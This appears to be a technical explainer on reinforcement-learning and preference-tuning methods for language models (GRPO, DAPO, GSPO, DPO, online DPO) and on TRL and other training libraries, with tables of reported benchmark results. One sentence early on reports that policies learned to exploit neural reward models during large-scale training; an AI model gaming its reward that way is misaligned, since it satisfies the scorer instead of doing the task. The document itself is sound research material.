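| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, after SFT | 671 billion parameters, no SFT |
| Reward | trained reward model | program checking answer and format |
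| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum answer length | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Main result | MATH, 46.8% to 51.7% | AIME 2024, 15.6% to 77.9% |

For maths problems, R1-Zero had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler checked its code against a set of test cases. Answers that enclosed their reasoning in the required tags earned a second reward, with equal weight. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found that policies learned to exploit them in large-scale training, and retraining the reward models would have required more computation. It did use reward models for general questions, in the last 400 steps of R1's final reinforcement-learning stage.

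A checking program needs answers in a form it can compare. The example checker in TRL's documentation compares text exactly, so it would mark "0.5" as wrong if the stored solution were "1/2". *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite problems so that their answers were whole numbers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asked for a + b + c.

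R1-Zero's gain was large, but not everything the model could do afterwards came from GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. The prompt can also make a base model look weaker than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths tests when it received the bare questions, and 0.0% when the same questions came in R1's prompt template. Some of the gain from training with that template therefore comes from recovering an ability the model already had. Llama-3.2-3B improved very little under the same kind of training until it was pretrained further on mathematics.

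### Why many recipes drop the KL penalty

The case for setting β to zero depends on the type of reward. The penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which a reward model is accurate. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based checker doesn't need this protection, since a correct final answer is correct however unusual the text before it. *DAPO* adds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length, so the penalty would hinder a change that developers want. Even with the penalty, R1-Zero could move a lot, because DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run.

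Without the KL penalty, the trainer doesn't have to store the reference model or run it on every answer. But the objective then has no measure of how far the model has drifted from the reference model in total. Clipping limits the change in each round of training, but these changes compound. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten rounds ends up 6.2 times as likely.

Drift matters most for qualities that the checker doesn't measure. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, even with the small KL penalty. DeepSeek corrected this in R1 by adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. The original argument for a KL penalty still applies when the reward comes from a learned model or a judge.

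### Dividing by the standard deviation

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that when answers are either right or wrong, the update from a group is the difference between the average update from the correct answers and the average update from the wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If p is the share of correct answers, this multiplier is √(p(1 − p)). It would be p(1 − p) if the advantage formula did not divide by the standard deviation.

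| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Group's weight in GRPO | Weight without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A group split evenly between correct and incorrect answers has the largest effect with or without division by the standard deviation, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* also notes. But the division gives very hard and very easy questions more relative weight. A group with one correct answer has 48% of an even group's weight with the division and 23% without it.

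*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this as a bias and proposes Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by answer length. The paper's experiments made both changes at once, so they don't show how much dividing by the standard deviation matters. Extra weight on hard questions may also be useful. A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the size of the updates steady without favouring particular questions. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists this among TRL's options. Some papers, including *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), also use the name GRPO for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

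### DAPO: wider clipping and dynamic sampling

DAPO's initial run of ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B reached only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same model. The policy's answers quickly became almost identical, so there was little to compare within each group.

The DAPO paper attributes part of the problem to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its limit of 1.08 is above 1. Likely tokens can therefore become near-certain, while unlikely ones, which might start a new line of reasoning, hardly gain. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28. The rare token can then reach only 0.0128 in one round, but ten rounds at the limit would multiply its probability by 11.8 instead of 6.2. The lower limit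 stays at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens to zero. DeepSeek had gone much further and set ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement-learning stage. That allows an elevenfold increase and puts no limit on decreases, since the lower limit becomes −9 and the ratio can't be negative.

DAPO's other main change, dynamic sampling, deals with groups in which every answer has the same reward. As the policy improves, it answers more problems correctly on every attempt, so fewer groups in each batch contribute to the update and the update becomes noisier. DAPO discards these groups and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of groups with differing rewards. This requires more generation, but in DAPO's test the policy reached the same accuracy sooner.

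| Changes, added one after another | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Wider upper clipping | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but each change was tested on top of the earlier ones, so a different order might have produced different gains. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) tested the two ideas separately and found that both improved on standard GRPO. Its best upper clipping limit was 1.4, higher than DAPO's.

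### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

GRPO weights each token's update by the same ratio that PPO clips, the token's current probability divided by its old one. This is meant to correct for training on text from a slightly older policy. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the correction doesn't work token by token, because reweighting is accurate on average over many samples, but the trainer has only one sampled token at each position. The ratios then mostly add noise, which builds up over long answers and can make training collapse.

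Their method, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with a single one for the answer:

s = (π(answer) / π_old(answer))^(1 / number of tokens)

The ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios and stays very close to 1, so Zheng and colleagues set the clipping limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004. If the log-probability of a correct 1,000-token answer rises by 0.3, s is 1.0003 and the whole answer contributes to the update, but a rise of 0.5 brings s to 1.0005 and excludes all 1,000 tokens. In their experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the policy learned more from the same amount of computation.

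GSPO helps most with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer, so token probabilities changed sharply even when the probability of the whole answer barely changed. GRPO trained this model properly only when the Qwen team recorded the old choice of experts and reused it. GSPO did not need this step, and the team used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models.

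Other researchers have confirmed GSPO's stability but questioned the explanation for it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests, on preliminary evidence from the same model, that GSPO works because it clips whole answers, and that the sequence-level weighting may be unnecessary. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reproduced GSPO's results on large mixture-of-experts models, but found that treating all tokens alike made learning less efficient. Its alternative groups tokens by how uncertain the model was when it generated them, and gives each group its own ratio.

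GSPO differs from GRPO only when the trainer takes several steps on the same answers, because every ratio is 1 on the first step under both methods.

### When generation and training software disagree

Even these first-step ratios can be wrong. Developers generate answers with fast software such as vLLM and compute gradients with a different program. The two programs use the same weights but can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same token, for instance because they round numbers differently. The trainer then computes the update as if the current policy had generated the answers, although they came from a slightly different distribution.

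The usual correction weights each token's update by the token's probability in the training software divided by its probability in the generation software. If these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.20, the weight is 1.25. If they are 0.20 and 0.05, the weight is 4, and a few such tokens could dominate the batch. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, for example at 2, while masked importance sampling discards tokens whose weights fall outside a chosen range.

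Trainers can also compute one weight for the whole answer. In theory this is correct, because weights for single tokens leave the update biased. But the exact weight is a product over all the tokens, so a 1% discrepancy in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens can multiply it by about 21,000. Truncating or masking these weights keeps them usable but introduces some bias.

These details matter more as reinforcement learning runs grow. According to Lambert's lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model of October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

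### Which repairs are in use in 2026

DAPO's changes have become a common starting point. *FIPO* (2026) uses DAPO, with no KL penalty, as its main baseline, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on DAPO's wider clipping and dynamic sampling. TRL's standard GRPO loss also uses DAPO's equal weighting of tokens, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes, although TRL does not support dynamic sampling.

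Researchers choose GSPO for long tasks and mixture-of-experts models. *ACLArena* (2026) trains agents with it at every stage, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses it to keep the choice of experts stable. TRL turns on the correction for mismatched software by default when vLLM generates the answers. Lambert's lecture also covers score centring, a newer technique for off-policy training that the developers of Ripple-65B have adopted. TRL still offers Dr. GRPO's undivided advantages as a setting, but there is less evidence that recent projects rely on them.

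### Two samples and the resemblance to DPO

With a group of two, GRPO looks much like DPO. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and the trainer raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one. If both are right or both are wrong, the advantages are zero and the trainer does nothing.

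Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that this contrast makes GRPO work at any group size, and that a larger group only gives a more precise estimate of the difference between right and wrong answers. Both kinds of answer come from the same policy and prompt, so their gradients are correlated, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of the noise. If the correlation is 0.8, the best-weighted subtraction removes 64% of the variance. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO and DPO both add up differences between the gradients of a better and a worse answer, and differ only in the positive weights they give those differences.

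Wu and colleagues tested the idea by comparing groups of two with groups of 16. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests, calculated from their results:

| Model and training questions | Before | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Training hours (2 / 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 / 38.4 |
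| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO questions | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO questions | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 / 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that pairs achieved 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the generated answers and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes what the models could do before this training. For the distilled DeepSeek model, pairs achieved about 85% of the improvement that groups of 16 did. This is still a good trade-off, and it is strong evidence against the belief that GRPO needs large groups to estimate the average reward accurately.

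Training with pairs may work poorly on hard questions, because a policy that succeeds 1% of the time produces a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer only 2% of the time. Wu and colleagues reply that eight pairs are as likely to contain a success as one group of 16, and that the policy can improve between pairs. The comparison holds only if the total number of answers is the same, but in their main experiment the runs with pairs used an eighth as many. The results on AIME 2025 are inconclusive. With pairs, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 9.6 percentage points lower for the distilled model but 4.6 points higher for Qwen 7B trained on MATH.

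GRPO resembles DPO in the direction of its update, though *ReNCE* (2026) argues that calling a method contrastive does not by itself specify an objective. In practice, GRPO trains online, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. DPO also learns from every labelled pair, including those where both answers are correct but an annotator preferred one. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO learns nothing from such a pair because both answers receive the same reward.

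DPO and GRPO updates also diminish for different reasons. DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards grows. GRPO with β = 0 has no reference model, and a pair with one right and one wrong answer keeps its advantages of +1 and −1 however unlikely the wrong answer has become. Updates from a prompt stop when the policy's answers to it are all right or all wrong.

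Wu and colleagues' analysis covers only right-or-wrong rewards, and pairs are riskier with a learned reward model. Dividing by the standard deviation turns any two unequal scores into exactly +1 and −1, whether they differ by 5 or by 0.01, so a near-tie counts as much as a clear preference. In a group of 16, the scaled scores still show which answers stand out from the rest.

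## Running the methods with TRL and other libraries

Each trainer in TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) saves a new model, which the next trainer can load. Developers choose only a few settings and use the library's defaults for the rest.

### From a dataset row to a tuned model

Each row of a preference dataset has three fields. In an example from Hugging Face's DPO documentation, the prompt asks what colour the sky is, the "chosen" answer is blue and the "rejected" answer is green. Each field can hold plain text or a list of messages labelled by speaker. For messages, the trainer applies the model's chat template, which joins them into one text and marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The trainer doesn't add these markers to plain text, so a developer who stores conversations that way may train a chat model on inputs that lack the markers around every real user's message.

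The trainer then converts the text to tokens and cuts off the end of anything over the limit, which for DPO defaults to 1,024 tokens for the prompt and response combined. A 1,500-token math solution would lose its final answer, which may be the only reason the annotator preferred it.

| Trainer | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| SFTTrainer | pretrained model, example conversations | a model that answers questions |
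| DPOTrainer | SFT model, preference pairs | the tuned policy |
| RewardTrainer | SFT model, preference pairs | a scorer with a single output |
| GRPOTrainer | SFT model, prompts, a scorer or checking program | the tuned policy |

The DPO stage takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
from datasets import load_dataset
from trl import DPOConfig, DPOTrainer

pairs = load_dataset("json", data_files="pairs.jsonl", split="train")
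settings = DPOConfig(output_dir="tuned-model", beta=0.1, learning_rate=1e-6)
trainer = DPOTrainer(model="my-sft-model", args=settings, train_dataset=pairs)
trainer.train()
trainer.save_model()
```

The program doesn't specify a reference model, so the trainer uses the policy's starting weights as the reference. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* also gives one-line commands, such as `trl dpo`, that require no Python code.

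The RLHF route uses the same pairs to train a reward model with RewardTrainer. The developer then gives the reward model's location to GRPOTrainer as its reward function. The GRPO stage is much slower than DPO. Hugging Face's example run, which trains a half-billion-parameter model on maths problems, takes about a day on eight GPUs.

### Fitting the run into memory

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can train two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the frozen matrix. Together, the thin matrices contain 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as the original matrix.

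Full DPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 126 GB of memory, including the reference model. If LoRA trains 0.8% as many parameters, the total falls to about 15 GB. The reference model then takes no extra memory, because switching off the adapter restores the original model. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which reduces their memory from 14 GB to 3.5 GB.

Two defaults can cause problems for people who use adapters. DPOTrainer loads a model in 32-bit precision when the developer gives only its name, so the frozen weights take twice as much memory as they would in 16-bit. The default learning rate is meant for training the whole model. Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5 for adapters, ten times the default, but users have to set this themselves.

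Developers who train all the weights can instead have TRL compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, which saves 14 GB in this example. This doesn't work with datasets streamed from disk or the network. It also can't be combined with periodic updates to the reference model, because the stored values would then be out of date.

### Reading the logs

DPO's loss should start at 0.693, and a first value far from this suggests that the developer supplied the wrong reference model. TRL also logs the average implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, the margin between them, and the "accuracy", which is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

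High accuracy doesn't mean that the policy is more likely to write the preferred answer, because the margin measures only the change relative to the reference model. TRL also logs the log-probabilities, which can be used to check this.

| Log entry | What it measures | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` (DPO) | implicit reward of preferred answers | falls below zero as the margin grows |
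| `rewards/margins` (DPO) | gap between the implicit rewards | grows very quickly, perhaps because an easy cue such as length separates the answers |
| `rewards/accuracies` (DPO) | share of pairs with a positive gap | near 100% in training but flat on held-out pairs |
| `completions/mean_length` (GRPO) | average answer length | rises with the reward while the answers get no better |
| `completions/clipped_ratio` (GRPO) | share of answers cut off at the length limit | high, so the checker often misses the final answer |
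| `frac_reward_zero_std` (GRPO) | share of samples from groups with identical rewards | near 1, so there is almost nothing to learn from |
| `entropy` (both) | how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens | falls towards zero, which in GRPO makes the sampled answers alike |

By default, DPOTrainer goes through the data three times and doesn't test the policy on held-out pairs. Training accuracy and margin would rise together even if the policy were only memorising the pairs. To distinguish memorisation from generalisation, the developer must set some pairs aside and switch evaluation on.

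GRPO's loss is a poor guide to progress. A reply in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* explains that the advantages in a group cancel out, leaving only the KL penalty in the loss. The gradients are not zero, so the policy still learns. The advantages cancel exactly only if every answer has the same total weight. TRL now weights every token equally, so longer answers get more weight. Suppose a group has one correct answer of 100 tokens, with an advantage of 1.73, and three wrong answers of 200 tokens each, with advantages of −0.58. Even without a KL penalty, the loss is 0.25, only because the wrong answers are longer.

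TRL records the KL divergence in GRPO only when β is above zero. The default is zero, so a standard run doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A developer who wants this measurement has to set at least a small KL penalty, which also requires loading the reference model.

When it released version 1.0, Hugging Face admitted that people often judge training by "vibes" and announced plans for automatic warnings, for example when the spread of rewards within groups approaches zero. Training failures are difficult for users to diagnose. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, searched 7,075 public issues and discussions from seven reinforcement-learning libraries and found 48 that reported a training failure. In 23 of these, the user described a collapse or divergence without naming a cause.

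### What the defaults decide

TRL's defaults for DPO match the settings that Hugging Face lists for the original paper, except for the batch size. Its defaults for GRPO differ in several ways:

| Setting | Original papers | TRL default |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| DPO, learning rate | 1e-6 | 1e-6 |
| DPO, pairs per update | 64 | 8 per processor |
| GRPO, KL coefficient β | 0.04 (DeepSeekMath), 0.001 (R1) | 0 |
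| GRPO, weight in the loss | equal for each answer | equal for each token |
| GRPO, answers per prompt | 64 (DeepSeekMath), 16 (R1) | 8 |
| GRPO, maximum answer length | 1,024 tokens (DeepSeekMath), 32,768 (R1) | 256 tokens |

A default value that matches the original paper may still be wrong for another model. The best β that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model was far below TRL's default of 0.1, so a comparison run on default settings can understate DPO's performance.

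The zero KL coefficient in GRPO is harder to defend as a general default. Hugging Face justifies it with studies of reasoning, in which a program checks the answers. But it also applies when a user trains with a learned reward model, where the argument for a penalty is strongest. The 256-token limit is also too short for most reasoning. The checker normally gives zero to responses cut off before the final answer, and TRL trains on these responses unless the user excludes them.

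Some settings have no effect unless the user changes another one. Hugging Face's configuration for reproducing DAPO, as printed, raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28 but keeps TRL's default of taking only one step on each batch of answers. Clipping never occurs with a single step, so DAPO's higher limit has no effect.

Defaults also change between versions. In version 0.14, GRPOTrainer used the original paper's loss. According to the same forum thread, it later switched to a variant called "bnpo", which averages over the tokens in each processor's share of the batch. The current token weighting dates from August 2025, according to Pan. The same script could therefore train on three different losses, depending on the installed version.

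The documentation isn't always reliable on these changes. The GRPO page from around version 1.6 lists a correction to the KL estimate as off by default, while the index of papers from around version 1.10 lists it as on. The GRPO page also gives two different defaults for handling disagreements between the generation and training software. One caps the weight of individual tokens, and the other discards whole answers. The safest record of a run is the full configuration the program actually used and the version number.

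### Version 1.0 and the releases since

TRL began as research code more than six years before Hugging Face released version 1.0 on 31 March 2026. Because other libraries depend on TRL, Hugging Face split it into a stable part and an experimental part. The stable part follows semantic versioning, under which an incompatible change requires a new major version, such as 2.0. Trainers in the experimental part can change or disappear in any release.

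When TRL 1.0 was released, its stable trainers covered SFT, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. ORPO was experimental, and users have to import its trainer from `trl.experimental.orpo`. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation also lists PPO as experimental, so the stable trainers no longer cover the classic RLHF recipe.

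Hugging Face promotes a trainer when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it, so experimental status doesn't reflect how well ORPO or PPO works. Users still risk losing an experimental trainer, and Pan found that TRL had already removed three. Public demand is hard to measure because requests are rare. Across all seven libraries, the most requested method, DAPO's dynamic sampling, drew eight requests in 21 months.

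TRL later reached version 1.12. Version 1.3 brought KTO's code closer to DPO's, which Hugging Face described as preparation for promoting KTO. According to the package page, Hugging Face's *TRL*, users could import KTO from the stable package by version 1.11, and a trainer for distillation, which teaches one model to match another's predictions, had also become stable.

TRL has also added asynchronous trainers. In ordinary GRPO, the processors that update the policy sit idle while the policy generates answers. An asynchronous trainer generates answers and updates the policy at the same time. This wastes less time, but some of the answers come from a slightly older version of the policy. Before designing its own version, Hugging Face compared sixteen libraries that already worked this way and published the results in *Keep the Tokens Flowing*.

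### The other libraries

OpenRLHF and verl are built for large reinforcement-learning runs. Both spread the work over many machines and use separate, fast software to generate answers. Tinker is a paid service from Thinking Machines, which runs the hardware while the user controls training through an API. LLaMA-Factory, Axolotl and Unsloth are designed to make training easier or cheaper, and use TRL for some or all of their preference methods.

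The table draws on Hugging Face's comparison of March 2026, which left out Axolotl and Unsloth because they build on TRL.

| Library | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning | Scale | Monthly downloads | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | DPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO, IPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | one processor to several machines | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| OpenRLHF | DPO | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | many machines | 3,600 | 9,200 |
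| verl | none | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, DAPO and others | tested at 671 billion parameters | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| Tinker | building blocks only | building blocks only | large models, on the company's hardware | 363,300 | 3,000 |
| LLaMA-Factory | DPO, KTO, ORPO, through TRL | PPO, through TRL | one processor to several machines | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| Axolotl, Unsloth | through TRL | through TRL | not compared | not compared | not compared |

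Hugging Face is an interested party: it chose the criteria and acknowledges that some of the ratings are its own judgements. The entry for Tinker looks too harsh, since Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes a ready-made DPO recipe with three datasets and recommended settings. The recipe is in a companion package, which may explain the omission.

The download figures also overstate TRL's lead in users, because installing a library that depends on TRL can count as a download, and so can running an automated test. The order by stars is very different, with LLaMA-Factory far ahead and verl slightly above TRL.

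Independent evidence supports TRL's reputation for breadth and verl's for speed. Pan traced methods published since the start of 2025 and found 30 in verl, 24 in TRL and 9 in OpenRLHF. TRL added GSPO three days after the GSPO paper appeared. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) compared verl and TRL on the same 7-billion-parameter model. On maths problems, verl processed 1,500 tokens per second on each processor and TRL processed 730. On an internal moderation task, verl processed 4,600 and TRL 1,854.

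TRL appears to be rare in the largest runs. Pan read technical reports on 13 open models with at least 100 billion parameters, and none named TRL as the training library. Four named other open libraries from the study, and most of the rest described the developers' own systems.

### Same method, different library

Libraries can implement a method of the same name differently. The GRPO instructions in version 0.4 of verl's documentation include turning on the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, whereas TRL leaves it off by default. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that TRL, verl and OpenRLHF also have different defaults for token weighting, clipping and groups with identical rewards. TRL's GRPO page alone lists eight losses. Masters and colleagues conclude that GRPO results from two papers are not comparable unless both papers specify the variant they used.

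Error handling can also change what a policy learns. If a checking program crashes, the library Verifiers gives the answer a reward of zero. If the answer was correct, training still makes it less likely, and the false zero lowers the group average with which the trainer compares the other answers. TRL's GRPO trainer does not count a missing reward as zero.

Masters and colleagues also describe a fault in verl that six users reproduced. When verl prepared conversations for training, the chat template inserted empty reasoning sections that were absent during generation. This shifted the mask that marks the model's own words by tens of tokens, so verl trained the model partly on the wrong text. In another case, users of OpenRLHF got different reward curves from the same random seed after changing only the version of vLLM, the software that generated the answers.

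Unsloth can interfere with experiments that are supposed to use TRL alone. *AlignTune* (2026), which presents a toolkit for switching between the two libraries, warns that developers have to manage the order in which a program loads them. Otherwise, a comparison between the two may not measure what the developer intended.

Most of this evidence comes from reading code and bug reports. It shows that implementations differ, but not how much each difference changes a finished model's scores. Older work on reinforcement learning suggests that the effect can be large. Pan cites a study that attributed much of PPO's reported advantage over its predecessor, TRPO, to details of the code.

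Scores vary between runs even when the library stays the same. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent three times with nearly identical settings, although one run used a different learning rate. On benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks, the scores varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, mostly because the tests were small. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, chance gives a standard error of 5 points. A 3-point difference between two libraries on such a test would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference, especially if each result came from a single run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) criticizes researchers in this field for still publishing results from one random seed and reporting the best score reached during training as if it were typical.

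## How the methods compare on the same data

In most controlled comparisons, training on fresh answers, as PPO does, produces a better policy than training on fixed pairs, as DPO does. The gap ranges from less than one point to more than twenty, depending on the task and how well the researchers tuned each method. It isn't obvious why PPO should do better, because both methods can learn from the same labels and the answers that PPO generates during training contain no new human judgements.

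### PPO against DPO in 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO and PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. It also tested iterative DPO. In each round, the policy generates new answers, a reward model or test program labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
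| HH-RLHF dialogue, reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue and safety rows come from 7-billion-parameter models, and the two programming rows come from a 34-billion-parameter model. The dialogue scores come from a reward model that was not used in training. In GPT-4's comparisons of the dialogue answers, PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

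PPO's lead depended on tuning. With the initial settings, the PPO policy solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's score. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, using a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. DPO's score of zero on CodeContests looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method, since the policy wrote many meaningless snippets. The DPO training pairs were programs from the dataset, not ones the model had written.

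Xu and colleagues traced much of DPO's weakness on safety to a similar mismatch. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions and then ran DPO on the SafeRLHF pairs, the model gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Two rounds of iterative DPO on the model's own answers reached 99.7%, about the same as PPO, but the answers remained much less helpful than PPO's.

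An example in the same paper shows how DPO can go wrong when it is trained on fixed pairs. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 50% of the time each and never gives C, and the only training pair labels A as better than B. The DPO loss is at its minimum for a policy that gives A 10% of the time, B 0% and C 90%. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out because the reference model never gives C.

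Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model based on Llama 2, and trained it on up to 60,908 pairs from each of five datasets. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than DPO's for every dataset. PPO led by the most in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness.

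The choice of dataset affected scores about nine times as much as the choice of method. DPO averaged 54.7 when trained on votes from the website Chatbot Arena and 61.0 when trained on UltraFeedback, a difference of 6.3 points, whereas PPO's average lead over DPO was 0.7 points. The paper's text says DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3 8B, but its reported averages are 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO.

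When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on unlabelled GSM8K prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. With general prompts, replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with the 70-billion-parameter one raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

### Online and semi-online DPO

PPO differs from DPO in both its loss and the source of its answers, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss and changes the source:

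1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model or checking program scores the answers.
3. The trainer forms a pair from each prompt's answers. With a reward model, it can take the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. With a checking program, it takes one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and skips the prompt if all the answers are correct or all are wrong.
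4. The trainer makes one DPO update on these pairs, and the updated policy writes the next batch of answers.

Semi-online DPO uses a separate copy of the policy to write the answers and updates that copy every *s* steps. With *s* = 10, the answers in the tenth step come from a policy that is nine updates old. Setting *s* to 1 gives online DPO, and never updating the copy gives offline DPO. A larger *s* saves time because the copy can answer the prompts for many steps in parallel. DPO can use these older answers because its loss doesn't assume that the current policy wrote them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that many methods researchers call online are batched in this way.

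In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared all these versions with GRPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked the final answers to maths problems, and a reward model scored replies to real users' chat requests, which have no single correct answer. Their version of GRPO took one step on each batch and did not divide by the standard deviation or the answer length.

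| Method | Steps between updates of the copy | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never updated | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
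| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

GPT-4o judged the two chat tests in the last columns. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and 23 on AlpacaEval 2. Maths training worked just as well when the copy that generates answers was updated every 100 steps instead of every step, but the same interval made chat training unstable.

Online DPO and GRPO had close scores on every test. On ArenaHard, GRPO led by 4 points when GPT-4o was the judge, but online DPO led by 5 when an earlier version of GPT-4 was the judge.

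The source of the reward made a larger difference. Online DPO on chat alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together brought it to 57.3% and gave a slightly higher AlpacaEval 2 score than chat alone.

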